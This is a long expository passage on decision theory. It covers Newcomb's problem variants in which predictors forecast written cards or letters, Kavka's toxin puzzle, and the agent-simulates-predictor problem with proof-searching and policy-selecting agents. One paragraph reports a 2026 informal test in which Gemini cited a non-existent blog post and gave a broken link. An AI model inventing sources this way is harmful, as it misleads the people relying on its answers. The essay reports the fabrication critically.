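EDT recommends writing "one box" on the card and then taking both boxes. What she writes is strong evidence about the contents of the opaque box, and once that is known, what she takes provides no further evidence about them.

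FDT gives the same advice if the forecast depends on how she decides what to write. Suppose the predictor models her answer to the card 80 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The tracking probability is then 0.8 for the card and zero for the boxes, and FDT gives the four plans the same values as EDT does. If the predictor instead guessed people's answers from their nationality, FDT would recommend taking both boxes and would rank both answers on the card equally.

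A CDT agent takes both boxes and is indifferent about what she writes on the card, since her answer can't change what is in the opaque box. She may write "one box", in which case she can expect $901,000. But any small preference will decide her answer. If avoiding a false statement is worth one cent to her, she will write "both boxes" and can expect $101,000.

The advice to take both boxes depends on the predictor having almost no ability to forecast what people take. Suppose the columnist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the predictor ignores cards and forecasts what people take, with an accuracy of 0.9. Taking one box then raises her chance of finding the million by 0.05 × 0.8, or four percentage points. This is worth $40,000 on average, so under EDT she should write "one box" and then take one box. She should take both only if she is at least about 99.9 per cent sure that the prize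 depends on the card.

She would have the same reason to write "one box" and take both boxes if the predictor could foresee both her card and her choice of boxes but filled the opaque box according to the card alone. She therefore need not be sure that the predictor can't forecast what she will do.

### A charge for writing "one box"

Now suppose that writing "one box" costs $1,000, while writing "both boxes" is free. Since the card doesn't bind her, she will take both boxes whatever she writes. Her possible results are these:

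| | Predictor expected "one box" | Predictor expected "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Write "one box" and pay | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Write "both boxes" | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in the original problem, except that paying the charge replaces leaving the transparent box behind. The original arguments therefore apply to the choice of what to write on the card. Writing "both boxes" is $1,000 better in either column. Yet at R = 0.9, people who pay to write "one box" average $900,000, while people who write "both boxes" average $101,000. EDT and FDT recommend paying, and CDT recommends writing "both boxes" and keeping the money.

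For a general charge F, EDT recommends paying when R > 1/2 + F/(2M). This is the familiar threshold with F in place of the sure prize K, which no longer affects the decision because everyone collects it. An EDT agent would pay up to $800,000 to write "one box" at R = 0.9, and up to $200,000 at R = 0.6. An FDT agent would pay whenever the tracking probability for the card is greater than F/M, and a CDT agent would pay nothing.

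Limiting the predictor to words moves the dispute from the choice of boxes to whatever behaviour the predictor can forecast. All three theories agree about taking both boxes, but as long as the behaviour it can forecast has some downside for the agent, EDT and CDT will still disagree about whether to accept that downside for the sake of good news.

### Letting the predictor see the card

CDT also recommends paying if the card influences the forecast. Suppose the columnist writes her answer before anyone fills the box, and the predictor reads it through a dirty window, misreading one card in ten. Writing "one box" instead of "both boxes" then raises the probability that the predictor fills the box from 0.1 to 0.9. With the $1,000 charge, CDT values writing "one box" at $900,000 and writing "both boxes" at $101,000, as EDT does.

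CDT still advises her not to pay if she writes the card before the forecast but the predictor doesn't see it. If she seals the card in an envelope at noon and the predictor makes a forecast at one o'clock without opening it, the card has no effect on the forecast.

A brain scanner could make it harder to judge whether the forecast comes before the choice. Neal says Slezak suggested that a predictor could use electrical signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal thinks a gap of less than half a second between the prediction and the choice of boxes is ridiculous, because the participant needs time to deliberate after the boxes are set. A predictor with a similar scanner could fill the box just before the columnist's pen touched the card. Her decision to write would then have caused the forecast, but the movement of her hand would not have.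 A CDT agent who evaluates the decision would pay the $1,000, but one who evaluates only the movement would not.

*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* describes a version in which the participant submits a computer program that will choose one box or two. She writes it before the forecast is made, and she is bound by what it chooses. A human programmer reads the code and works out what it will choose. The predictor needs no exotic powers, and even a causal decision theorist should submit a program that takes one box. If the programmer misjudged one program in ten, a one-boxing program would still earn the participant $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for a two-boxing program.

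When writing "one box" is free, the advice depends on these two features of the card:

| | The card binds the participant | The card does not bind her |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor never sees it | EDT and FDT: write "one box". CDT: write "both boxes" | EDT and FDT: write "one box", take both. CDT: write anything, take both |
| Predictor reads it before filling the box | All three: write "one box" | All three: write "one box", take both |

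### When words pass for deeds

So far the columnist has known that the prize depends on her card. A predictor could instead announce forecasts of what people will take, but make them by forecasting what people will write and assuming they will do as they write. Such a predictor could have an impressive record.

Suppose this predictor correctly predicts what 95 per cent of people write on their cards, and 90 per cent of people do as they write. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent and that half of all participants write each answer. Out of 1,000 participants, 900 do as they write, and the predictor's forecast matches what 855 of them choose. The other 100 do the opposite of what they write, so the forecast matches the choice of only the 5 whose cards the predictor got wrong. The predictor is therefore right about 860 of the 1,000 choices, or 86 per cent, and the rate is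 the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

How often people do what they write is an empirical question. Neal reports Spohn's view that the choice of boxes was effectively made before the prediction, because later reflection only reveals an opinion the participant already held. If that is right, participants who think carefully before writing their answer on a card should usually do what they wrote. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach quite a different conclusion. A participant who has handed in her card and seen that it doesn't bind her has an obvious reason to reconsider.

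A CDT agent takes both boxes. An EDT agent who knows only the 86 per cent record values one-boxing at $860,000 and two-boxing at $141,000, so she takes one box. An FDT agent also takes one box unless she is nearly certain that the forecast doesn't depend on how she chooses between the boxes.

Then they learn how the predictor works. If the EDT agent has written "one box", she now puts the chance of a full box at 95 per cent whatever she takes, so taking both boxes is worth $951,000 to her and taking one is worth $950,000. If she has written "both boxes", the figures are $51,000 and $50,000. She should take both in either case, and FDT gives the same advice. Only CDT gives the same advice at the boxes before and after they learn this. If an EDT or FDT agent learns of the mechanism before writing her card, she can also make sure she writes "one box".

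Learning too late can cost an agent money. An EDT agent might write "both boxes" without much thought and then, knowing only the record, take one box, expecting $860,000. But people who take one box after writing "both boxes" find the million only 5 per cent of the time, so her average payoff is $50,000.

If the record had included the cards, she could have discovered this by looking separately at the people who did not do as they wrote. The predictor was wrong about 95 per cent of them, although its overall success rate of 86 per cent looks like steady skill with occasional lapses. A predictor with real skill at forecasting deeds should be right about more of them.

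### Why the record decays

Participants who know the mechanism have a reason to write "one box" and then take both. If they do this, the predictor is still right about what they write 95 per cent of the time, but it is right about what they do only 5 per cent of the time. If a share s of all participants know the mechanism and exploit it, the predictor's success rate on what participants do falls to 0.86 − 0.81s.

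| Share who exploit the mechanism | Success rate on deeds | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| 25% | 66% | 86% | 46% |
| 50% | 46% | 86% | 68% |
| 80% | 21% | 86% | 86% |

The predictor's record is worse than coin-tossing once about 44 per cent of participants exploit the mechanism. But according to EDT, a newcomer who knows only the figures in the last two columns would still do better on average by taking one box until that share reaches about 80 per cent. Until then, too many two-boxers are people who wrote "both boxes" and found nothing. She could not work this out from a single success rate.

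Old successes can also hide the decline. If the first 900 participants did not know about the mechanism and the latest 100 all exploited it, the published figure would still be about 78 per cent. A participant should therefore look at the most recent results separately.

The predictor still forecasts what people write as well as before, and if anything, cards become easier to forecast once everyone has the same reason to write "one box". But the forecasts become less useful because what people write is now a worse guide to which boxes they take. If the predictor instead had a faithful model of how each person chooses between the boxes, publishing the model's details wouldn't help participants in the same way, because the forecast would reflect a plan to take both boxes.

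### Writers who have to mean it

It's harder to write a convincing letter about a plan one doesn't intend to carry out than to write two words one doesn't mean. Suppose the predictor now fills the box if it expects the columnist to write a letter that would persuade a careful reader that she will take one box, and it is right about such letters with probability 0.9. Suppose also that someone who means to take one box always writes a convincing letter, while someone who plans to take both succeeds with probability v.

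Sincerely writing that you will take one box, and then doing so, is worth $900,000. Bluffing and taking both is worth $501,000 if the bluff would convince the reader half the time, and $893,000 if it would do so 99 per cent of the time. Bluffing is better only if it would work more than 99.875 per cent of the time, so almost everyone does best to write sincerely and take one box.

A person may be unable to mean what they write or say. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks whether she has the intention. If she does, the money reaches her bank account hours before the time for drinking, and she can keep it without drinking the toxin.

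Forming the intention is harder than it sounds, because she knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. If she plans to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, so people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

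She could get around this by giving herself another reason to drink. Kavka considers a promise to someone who won't release her, and a contract that gives all her assets to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink. These arrangements would have the same effect as a binding card, but the billionaire's offer rules them out. Kavka grants that promising herself might work if she were one of the "strange people" who never release themselves from such promises.

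*The Toxin Puzzle* also contains a test like the one for the record on deeds. The person remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that earlier recipients of the offer won the million if and only if they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that there were no earlier recipients or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. The second report would suggest that people's intentions can differ from what they later do, and it would leave her with no evidential reason to drink.

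Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the reliable scanner with a fallible lie detector. The participant states what she intends, truthfully or falsely, and the detector judges whether she is lying. Wapner's example sets the cost of drinking at $100,000. The detector recognises a true statement 90 per cent of the time and a lie 80 per cent of the time. The expected values are:

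| | States her intention truthfully | Lies about it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Intends not to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

According to the table, the best option is to intend to drink and say so. If the detector were equally good with truths and lies, intending to drink would be better whenever its accuracy was above 1/2 + T/(2M), where T is the cost of drinking. This is the EDT threshold for Newcomb's problem, with illness in place of the lost $1,000. At T = $100,000 the threshold is 0.55, and Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 0.7 to 0.8. But he thinks a rational person can't follow this advice. She is left with the second row of the table, where her best option is to lie and hope for the 20 per cent chance that the detector misses the lie.

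Wapner's calculation assumes that anyone who intends to drink will drink. He defends this assumption with an example from Hoefer and co-authors, a golfer's follow-through. Nothing the golfer does after the ball leaves the club can affect its flight, but a golfer who knew that he couldn't follow through would be unable to swing properly. Likewise, a columnist who knows that she will take both boxes may be unable to write the letter.

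This separates EDT from FDT. Suppose bluffing never works, so v is zero. Once an EDT agent has written a letter she recognises as convincing, she would learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice of boxes, so she would take both. If she foresees this while writing, she can't honestly intend to take one, so her letter is unconvincing and she should expect $101,000. For an FDT agent, the forecast of whether her letter will be convincing depends on her choice of boxes, because whether she could write a convincing letter depends on what she would take. She would take one box, so she can sincerely intend to, and she can expect $900,000.

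EDT can recommend taking one box if the agent is a poor judge of her own letter. Taking one box may then be evidence that she meant what she wrote, and therefore that the predictor expected a convincing letter. If this evidence raises her probability that the opaque box is full by more than a tenth of a percentage point, EDT recommends taking one box. As with the tickle defence, EDT recommends taking both only if the agent knows herself very well.

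CDT does badly here even if the predictor reads the letter before filling the box. A CDT agent would pay to write a convincing letter, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she knows she will take both boxes afterwards, so she can't write a convincing letter unless she first binds herself to take only one box.

Kavka would presumably deny that the FDT agent has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, just as he denies that a millionaire has a reason to drink the toxin. An advocate of FDT can reply that this begs the question. If the agent's intention depends on what her decision procedure will recommend tomorrow, then a procedure that recommends taking both boxes costs her the million today. The disagreement is partly about psychology. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* notes that all available explanations of the puzzle appeal to a close link between intention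 and action, though in different ways. Its own explanation allows for extraordinary agents, such as Mele's imagined character Ted, who can form the intention when ordinary people can't. An FDT agent would have to be extraordinary in some similar way.

Goldstein and Cave, in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem*, treat Kavka's puzzle and Newcomb's as games in which someone tries to win a jackpot, and argue that both put her in a quandary she can't reason her way out of. The free card also offers a jackpot, but EDT and FDT have no trouble with it, because she can write "one box" while planning to take both. The quandary returns if writing the words costs money or if nobody can write them insincerely.

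Soares describes an everyday version of the problem, set in a job interview. A candidate who looks confident will get a job worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who looks shy won't get it, and if she acts boldly she will also be laughed at, which she values at minus $10. In this example, people who are going to act boldly look confident from the start, and people who are going to act timidly look shy. A candidate who decides to be timid because it is safer once the interview has begun therefore loses the job. This depends on her demeanour responding to her plan. If she looks shy for reasons that she can't change by deciding differently, she should act timidly and avoid the laughter.

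### Shared choices and private drawings

The card has only two possible answers, so forecasting it is much easier than forecasting everything that someone might write. An exchange between Joe Carlsmith and Soares illustrates this difference.

Carlsmith imagines two perfect copies of a deterministic AI system in rooms light-years apart, each with the same whiteboard and markers and receiving exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. CDT recommends keeping the thousand, because neither copy can influence the other. Carlsmith finds this crazy, since the copies are certain to do the same thing, and both will be rich if they send the money. He adds that whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's, and that they could not write different words even if offered ten million dollars to do so.

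Carlsmith then allows the copies to differ slightly, perhaps because one has a red hat and the other a blue one, or because the copying process introduces small errors. Such differences might make the two whiteboards diverge, but he thinks the copies would very probably still press the same button.

Soares replied that only a copy of someone's entire mind, in matching surroundings, would reproduce whatever she wrote or drew. It's much easier to find another mind that gives the same answer to a simple decision problem. Two people who notice that they are in the same simple game may do the same arithmetic and choose the same act, although neither controls the other. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures probably wouldn't match, because a drawing depends on too many personal details.

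Soares accordingly imagines a weaker predictor than Omega, the near-infallible predictor in many versions of the problem. Omega's little sister, Omicron, can easily tell whether a participant will one-box but can't tell what the participant will draw. She is nearly the reverse of a predictor who can forecast only words. If Omicron fills the opaque box for people she expects to one-box, FDT and EDT recommend one-boxing, and her inability to predict drawings doesn't matter. If she instead fills it for people she expects to draw a kitten, she is only guessing, so participants should draw whatever they like, refuse to pay anything to draw a kitten, and take both boxes.

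Omicron's success depends on the participant choosing by simple reasoning. Soares says that people still wavering between decision theories rely on much more that is particular to them, such as their temperament and the arguments they have heard recently. Their choices may be nearly as hard for Omicron to predict as a drawing. Soares says his own choice comes from a simple procedure that many minds could share.

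A predictor may also be unable to foresee a coin toss. In the discussion *How to formalize predictors*, one participant objects to requiring a predictor to foresee not only a person's internal decision-making but also every source of randomness she might use. Another finds the objection at least somewhat convincing but would like a theory that doesn't rely on agents being able to escape prediction. In the card game, though, a player gains nothing by tossing a coin. If a fair coin chooses her answer and the predictor can only guess, she can expect $501,000, compared with $901,000 if she writes "one box".

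Soares's distinction also makes a predictor that can forecast only words seem less strange. A predictor that forecast long passages by reproducing someone's whole train of thought could very probably forecast her choice of boxes too. One that can forecast what she will write or say but not what she will do more likely relies on her habits of phrase and the opinions she has already published.

### Forecasts from past writing

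The columnist's editor is probably a predictor of this kind. If the columnist has published several defences of one-boxing, the editor can forecast "one box" without considering how the columnist will reason about the card. Suppose the columnist remembers her columns and knows that the editor relies on them alone, and so has a 95 per cent chance of expecting "one box" whatever she now writes. Her choice of what to write on the card then gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Under EDT she should refuse the $1,000 charge, write "both boxes" and take both, for an expected $951,000.

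She would have to be very confident about the editor's method. If writing "one box" raised her estimate of the chance that the editor expected it by even a fifth of a percentage point, writing it would be worth $2,000 to her and she should pay. A columnist who isn't sure how the editor interpreted an ambiguous paragraph from ten years ago could easily have that much doubt.

A UDT agent might pay to write "one box" even if she knew the editor's method exactly. Her columns may have come from the same decision process she is about to use on the card. If so, a plan to pay would have made her columns more likely to favour one-boxing, and the editor more likely to expect "one box" from her. If she wrote the columns to please a previous editor, or has since changed how she reasons, the plan would not have had this effect, and she should keep her $1,000.

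CDT can recommend cultivating a reputation for one-boxing, provided the agent starts early enough. A CDT agent who expected to play the game in ten years' time could begin publishing columns in defence of one-boxing now, because they would influence the editor. She wouldn't have to believe what she wrote, and she would still take both boxes when she played. If the predictor could see how she actually decides, she would need a real disposition to one-box, which is harder to acquire than a reputation.

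A forecast based on someone's public associations can succeed. In a small 2026 experiment, a blogger who could not recall ever writing publicly about Newcomb's problem asked three language models to guess the blogger's choice. All three predicted one-boxing, which the blogger does favour. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an 80 per cent chance of one-boxing, 10 per cent of two-boxing and 10 per cent of something else. Its evidence was the blogger's involvement in effective altruism and the rationalist community, and a link the blogger had once posted to a discussion of FDT. ChatGPT put the chance of one-boxing at 70 to 80 per cent. Gemini cited a blog post that did not exist and supplied a broken link to it.

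This is very weak evidence that the models can predict people's choices. The three guesses concern the same person and are probably based on the same general fact, that one-boxing is popular in the blogger's circles. A program that answered "one box" for everyone in those circles would have done equally well, and nobody tested the models on a two-boxer from the same community. Gemini's answer was right, although the evidence it cited was false. The blogger has only stated a preference and never faced the boxes, so the models forecast only what the blogger would say. The test can't be repeated fairly with this blogger because the answer is now public and later models may just repeat it.

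## Predictors with less computing power than the agent

A predictor can be right about an agent with far more computing power than its own. A chess beginner, for example, can be confident that a champion will take an undefended queen, even without being able to follow the champion's calculations. But the agent may be able to work out the predictor's forecast before choosing, and this ability can cost it the million.

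### A forecast the agent can work out

Slepnev (2011), in *Example decision theory problem*, published a puzzle that Gary Drescher had proposed in April 2010 under the name "agent simulates predictor". Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemma cases that raise the same difficulty. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. The trouble develops in five steps:

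1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast is now a known result, so the agent gives it the same probability, 1, whichever choice it considers.
3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can work through steps 1 to 3 as a general argument about agents of this kind. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes.
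5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent collects $1,000.

A UDT agent too weak to simulate the predictor would never reach step 2. It would treat the forecast as depending on its decision and take one box, and a predictor who understood this would fill the box.

A CDT agent would take both boxes anyway, and an EDT agent would do so once it knew the forecast. The result is more surprising for UDT because the forecast depends on how the agent decides. If the agent's procedure had led to one-boxing, a predictor reasoning about the procedure would have filled the box. The tracking probability is close to 1, so one-boxing should be about $999,000 better.

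UDT agents also leave the thousand behind when both boxes are transparent, so learning the forecast shouldn't by itself change their choice. But an agent that looks into a box makes an observation, which UDT doesn't update on when choosing a plan, whereas an agent that calculates the forecast learns a mathematical truth. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth from the start, so a UDT agent has no earlier state in which it was uncertain about the forecast.

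### How a search for proofs can mislead

We can state the difficulty precisely for programs that search for proofs. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and a proof is a finite string of symbols that follows the rules. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard system for the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger and can prove almost everything in ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

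A proof-searching UDT agent has access to its own source code and the code of a "world program" that computes its payoff. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent takes one box, the payoff is $1,000,000" and chooses the action for which it can prove the highest payoff.

In formal logic, however, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent will take both boxes, then "if the agent takes one box, the payoff is $0" and "if the agent takes one box, the payoff is $1 million" are both true. A true statement about an act the agent won't take can therefore mislead the agent.

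*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a case where this goes badly. An agent gets $5 for choosing action 1 and $10 for anything else. It receives a proof from another program, and if the proof shows that some action is at least as good as the alternatives, the agent takes that action. The other program looks for a proof of the statement X: "if the agent chooses action 1 the payoff is $5, and if it doesn't the payoff is at most $5".

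If X has a proof, the other program will find it and give it to the agent, which will choose action 1 and get $5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent didn't choose anything else. So if X is provable, X is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem any system that proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X. X therefore has a proof, and the agent gets $5 when it could have had $10.

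In agent simulates predictor, such a statement arises without anyone constructing it. The agent computes the forecast, concludes that the box is empty, and can prove that one-boxing would pay nothing and that two-boxing pays $1,000. Both statements are true, but the box is empty only because the predictor foresaw that the agent would reason this way.

### Exchanging the proof systems

Whether a proof-searching agent loses to a predictor that also searches for proofs depends on which has the stronger axioms and which can search longer. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof of two-boxing or no proof at all. The agent searches the proofs within its reach for an act that provably pays $1,001,000, then searches again for one that pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first such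 act it finds.

| | Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has the stronger axioms | ZFC, limited proof length | PA, much longer search | One-boxes, box full |
| Predictor has the stronger axioms | PA, much longer search | ZFC, limited proof length | Two-boxes, box empty |

In the top row, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the agent will one-box, the agent will one-box. The converse also holds, because the agent finishes in a limited number of steps and PA can verify any finite calculation step by step. The agent therefore has a short proof that it one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does, and so exactly when the predictor fills the box.

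It follows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent can't find a proof that either act pays $1,001,000. If it found such a proof for two-boxing, it would take both boxes, and by the same short argument the opaque box would be empty. ZFC would then be inconsistent. So the agent finds no proof on its first pass, and on its second it finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent takes one box, the predictor verifies this in PA, and the box is full.

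In the bottom row, the agent can search far enough to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor has left the box empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000. Because PA is sound, the agent can't prove that either act pays more than $1,000, so it still takes both. ZFC can express this argument in a short proof, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the box empty.

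A search through every proof in PA would never end if it found nothing, so a real agent has to limit its search. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same two results without limits by giving the agent and the predictor "halting oracles", imaginary devices that report at once whether a calculation will ever finish.

The losing agent also can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, let alone that of the stronger ZFC. For all the agent can prove, ZFC might be inconsistent, in which case the predictor could prove that the agent will one-box even when it won't. The agent therefore can't prove that the forecast will match its choice, and arguably an agent with no assurance that the predictor is right should take both boxes.

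That defence requires a proof when a modest probability would be enough, and the agent loses the million as a result. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is better if the forecast has more than one chance in a thousand of tracking the agent's decision, and few mathematicians think ZFC is at all likely to be inconsistent.

But stronger axioms alone would not get the agent a filled box. Suppose the agent could prove ZFC consistent and still searched far enough to reproduce the forecast. If the predictor filled the box, the agent would discover this on its first pass and take both boxes, so the predictor's proof of one-boxing would have been false. A sound predictor would therefore never fill the box for this agent. To get a filled box, the agent also has to stop searching before it learns the forecast, or have some reason not to act on it.

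### A predictor with a time limit

In Slepnev's limited predictor problem (2012), the predictor runs the agent's program for up to N steps instead of searching for proofs. If the program finishes within that limit, the predictor forecasts the choice the program made. Otherwise, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

In the earlier example, the predictor had to guess about people whose reasoning took a year. Here slow reasoners never find the million, so an agent that has passed the deadline should take both boxes. Before the deadline, an agent has a reason to hurry. If it thinks it can settle on one box in time with probability t, trying is worth t × M, while two-boxing is worth K. With the usual prizes, it should try if t is above 0.1 per cent.

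A program that immediately answers "one box" would win for any N large enough to let it finish. But it would also take one box if the predictor chose its prediction by tossing a coin, so it would be a poor guide to other problems. Slepnev wanted a general program that could read a description of its situation, work out how the payoff depends on its choice, and still finish in time. He hoped to find one that succeeded for every N above some bound.

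He found an obstacle for programs that work through possible proofs one after another. Suppose N is a number of 100 binary digits with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. The predictor's code has to contain N, and any proof about the predictor has to quote that code, so every useful proof is at least 100 bits long. There are about 2^100 shorter strings to try first, which is at least as many as N, so the agent misses the deadline before it reaches any string long enough to be a useful proof. With a larger patternless N the predictor waits longer, but the number of strings to try grows just as fast, so requiring N to be above some bound does not guarantee that the agent finishes in time.

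The difficulty disappears if N is huge but easy to describe. Slepnev's program tracks its own running time, so it can prove statements of the form "if I choose this act and finish within this time, the payoff is that". If the proof it needs has length L and takes at most g(L) steps to find, the program wins whenever N is larger than g(L). In his example g(L) is doubly exponential, roughly 10^(10^L). For a proof a million symbols long, N = 10^(10^(10^10)) is more than large enough, and we can write that number in a few characters.

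A halting oracle also solves the problem. The agent can pass all its hard questions to the oracle, which answers instantly, so the predictor can run the agent's whole program in a few steps. An ordinary computer can't do this, but the example shows that the agent loses only because its reasoning takes too long, not because one-boxing is hard to justify.

Slepnev concluded that a program can treat both its answer and its running time as choices. In this problem, finishing earlier with the same answer never hurts. A program can therefore look for the best combination of answer and running time, provided it finds one before the time is up.

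### The number-writing game

An agent can also lose to a weaker opponent who isn't trying to test it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything.

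The human doesn't know much about UDT, but she has heard that the UDT agent is a powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. She writes 9, the agent writes 1, and she gets $9 while the agent gets $1.

| The human writes | The agent's best reply | The human gets | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 8 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
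| 10 | any number | $10 or nothing | $0 |

She stops at 9 because if she wrote 10, the agent would gain nothing no matter what it replied, so she couldn't count on it to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, a contributor who had proposed a successor to UDT says that the game isn't in that post and that, as far as they know, they devised it first.

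The human can't predict the agent in detail, but she gains her advantage by correctly expecting it to make the best reply to whatever it foresees. The agent can predict her exact number but treats it as fixed. Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* compare her position to showing her number and leaving the room. They also compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Any driver who wants to live would swerve and lose to a car with a rock on the accelerator.

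The agent's foresight doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose it foresees a 9 with probability r and replies with 1, but otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 then earns the human $9 × r on average, while writing 5 guarantees her $5, so she should write 9 if r is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. She can exploit an agent that foresees a 9 just 60 per cent of the time, since writing 9 then earns her $5.40 on average.

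The agent could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees. A human who understood this would also write 5, because a 9 would earn her nothing. But a human who knew only that the agent was a good predictor would still write 9, and both would get nothing. If a share x of opponents would discover the policy and adapt, always writing 5 earns the agent $5 × x on average, while giving way earns it $1. The policy is therefore better if more than one opponent in five would adapt. Against an opponent who will write 9 no matter what, the agent does best by giving way.

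### Ignoring the forecast

An agent with plenty of computing power doesn't have to act on everything it works out. In agent simulates predictor, it could treat the forecast as it would treat a look into a transparent box, and choose in advance what to do for each result. There are four plans:

| If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 |
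| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 × x + $1,000 × (1 − x) |
| Take both | Take one | $1,001,000 × y |

Here x and y are the probabilities that the predictor forecasts one-boxing when it faces the plans in the last two rows. An agent with the third plan makes either forecast come true, so the predictor's choice between them may depend on some detail of how it looks for an answer. An agent with the fourth plan makes either forecast false. That plan would be best only if y were above 1,000/1,001, and a careful predictor that cannot make a correct forecast would have no reason to fill the box. The agent should therefore take one box whatever forecast it computes.

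The table assumes that the forecast depends on the plan, which the proof-searching agent fails to recognize. To use the table, the agent needs a rule for deciding which results of its own calculations to treat like observations. It can't treat them all this way, because it has to rely on some calculations to compare the plans.

A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post asked whether the agent could prove that any proof longer than some limit would earn it only $1,000. That would give the agent a reason to act on a shorter proof and collect the $1 million. The versions of UDT under discussion could prove this but couldn't act on it, because they had no rule for ignoring a proof they had already found.

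An agent with a rule for stopping early would also have to search long enough to establish that the predictor's forecasts are sound, yet stop soon enough for the predictor to prove what it will do. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length suggests that an agent that only searches for proofs is very unlikely to meet both requirements. An agent that acts on probabilities has a better chance, because it can come to trust the predictor's forecasts before it can prove that they are sound.

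### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation one hasn't finished. For example, someone may know the rules of multiplication and still be unsure whether the thousandth digit of a product is even. An agent with this kind of uncertainty about the forecast can estimate how likely the opaque box is to be full if it takes one box and if it takes both. If its estimates are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, it should take one box, as in the ordinary problem with a fallible predictor.

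The uncertainty ends when the agent completes the simulation. An agent that keeps thinking and always acts on its latest probabilities will still end up taking both boxes, and a predictor who knows this will leave the opaque box empty.

Conditional probabilities can also mislead an agent that is very sure of itself. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take one box and that the predictor's axioms are consistent. When it considers taking both boxes, it may think that, if it did so, the axioms would more likely be inconsistent and the predictor would have wrongly filled the box than that the predictor would be right. If it thinks the box would be full with a probability above 99.9 per cent if it took both, it will value two-boxing at more than a million dollars and take both. An agent with more doubt about its own behaviour wouldn't make this mistake, but an agent needs to trust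 itself to carry out plans with several steps.

### Choosing a policy early

The most developed remedy combines logical uncertainty with an early commitment. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) uses a "logical inductor", an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which traders bet on whether statements are true. Demski's agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it uses the results.

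Suppose the agent can think for a year and the predictor for a day, and the agent chooses its policy after an hour. The predictor can reproduce that hour and find out which policy the agent will follow. After an hour the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it can recognise that the forecast will depend on its policy. It therefore commits to one-boxing, and the predictor fills the box. The agent may work out the forecast during the rest of the year, but its policy is to take one box anyway.

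The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its estimate of the probability that the agent will one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever that estimate is at least 95 per cent, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95 per cent and average about $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to the estimate, the agent should always one-box.

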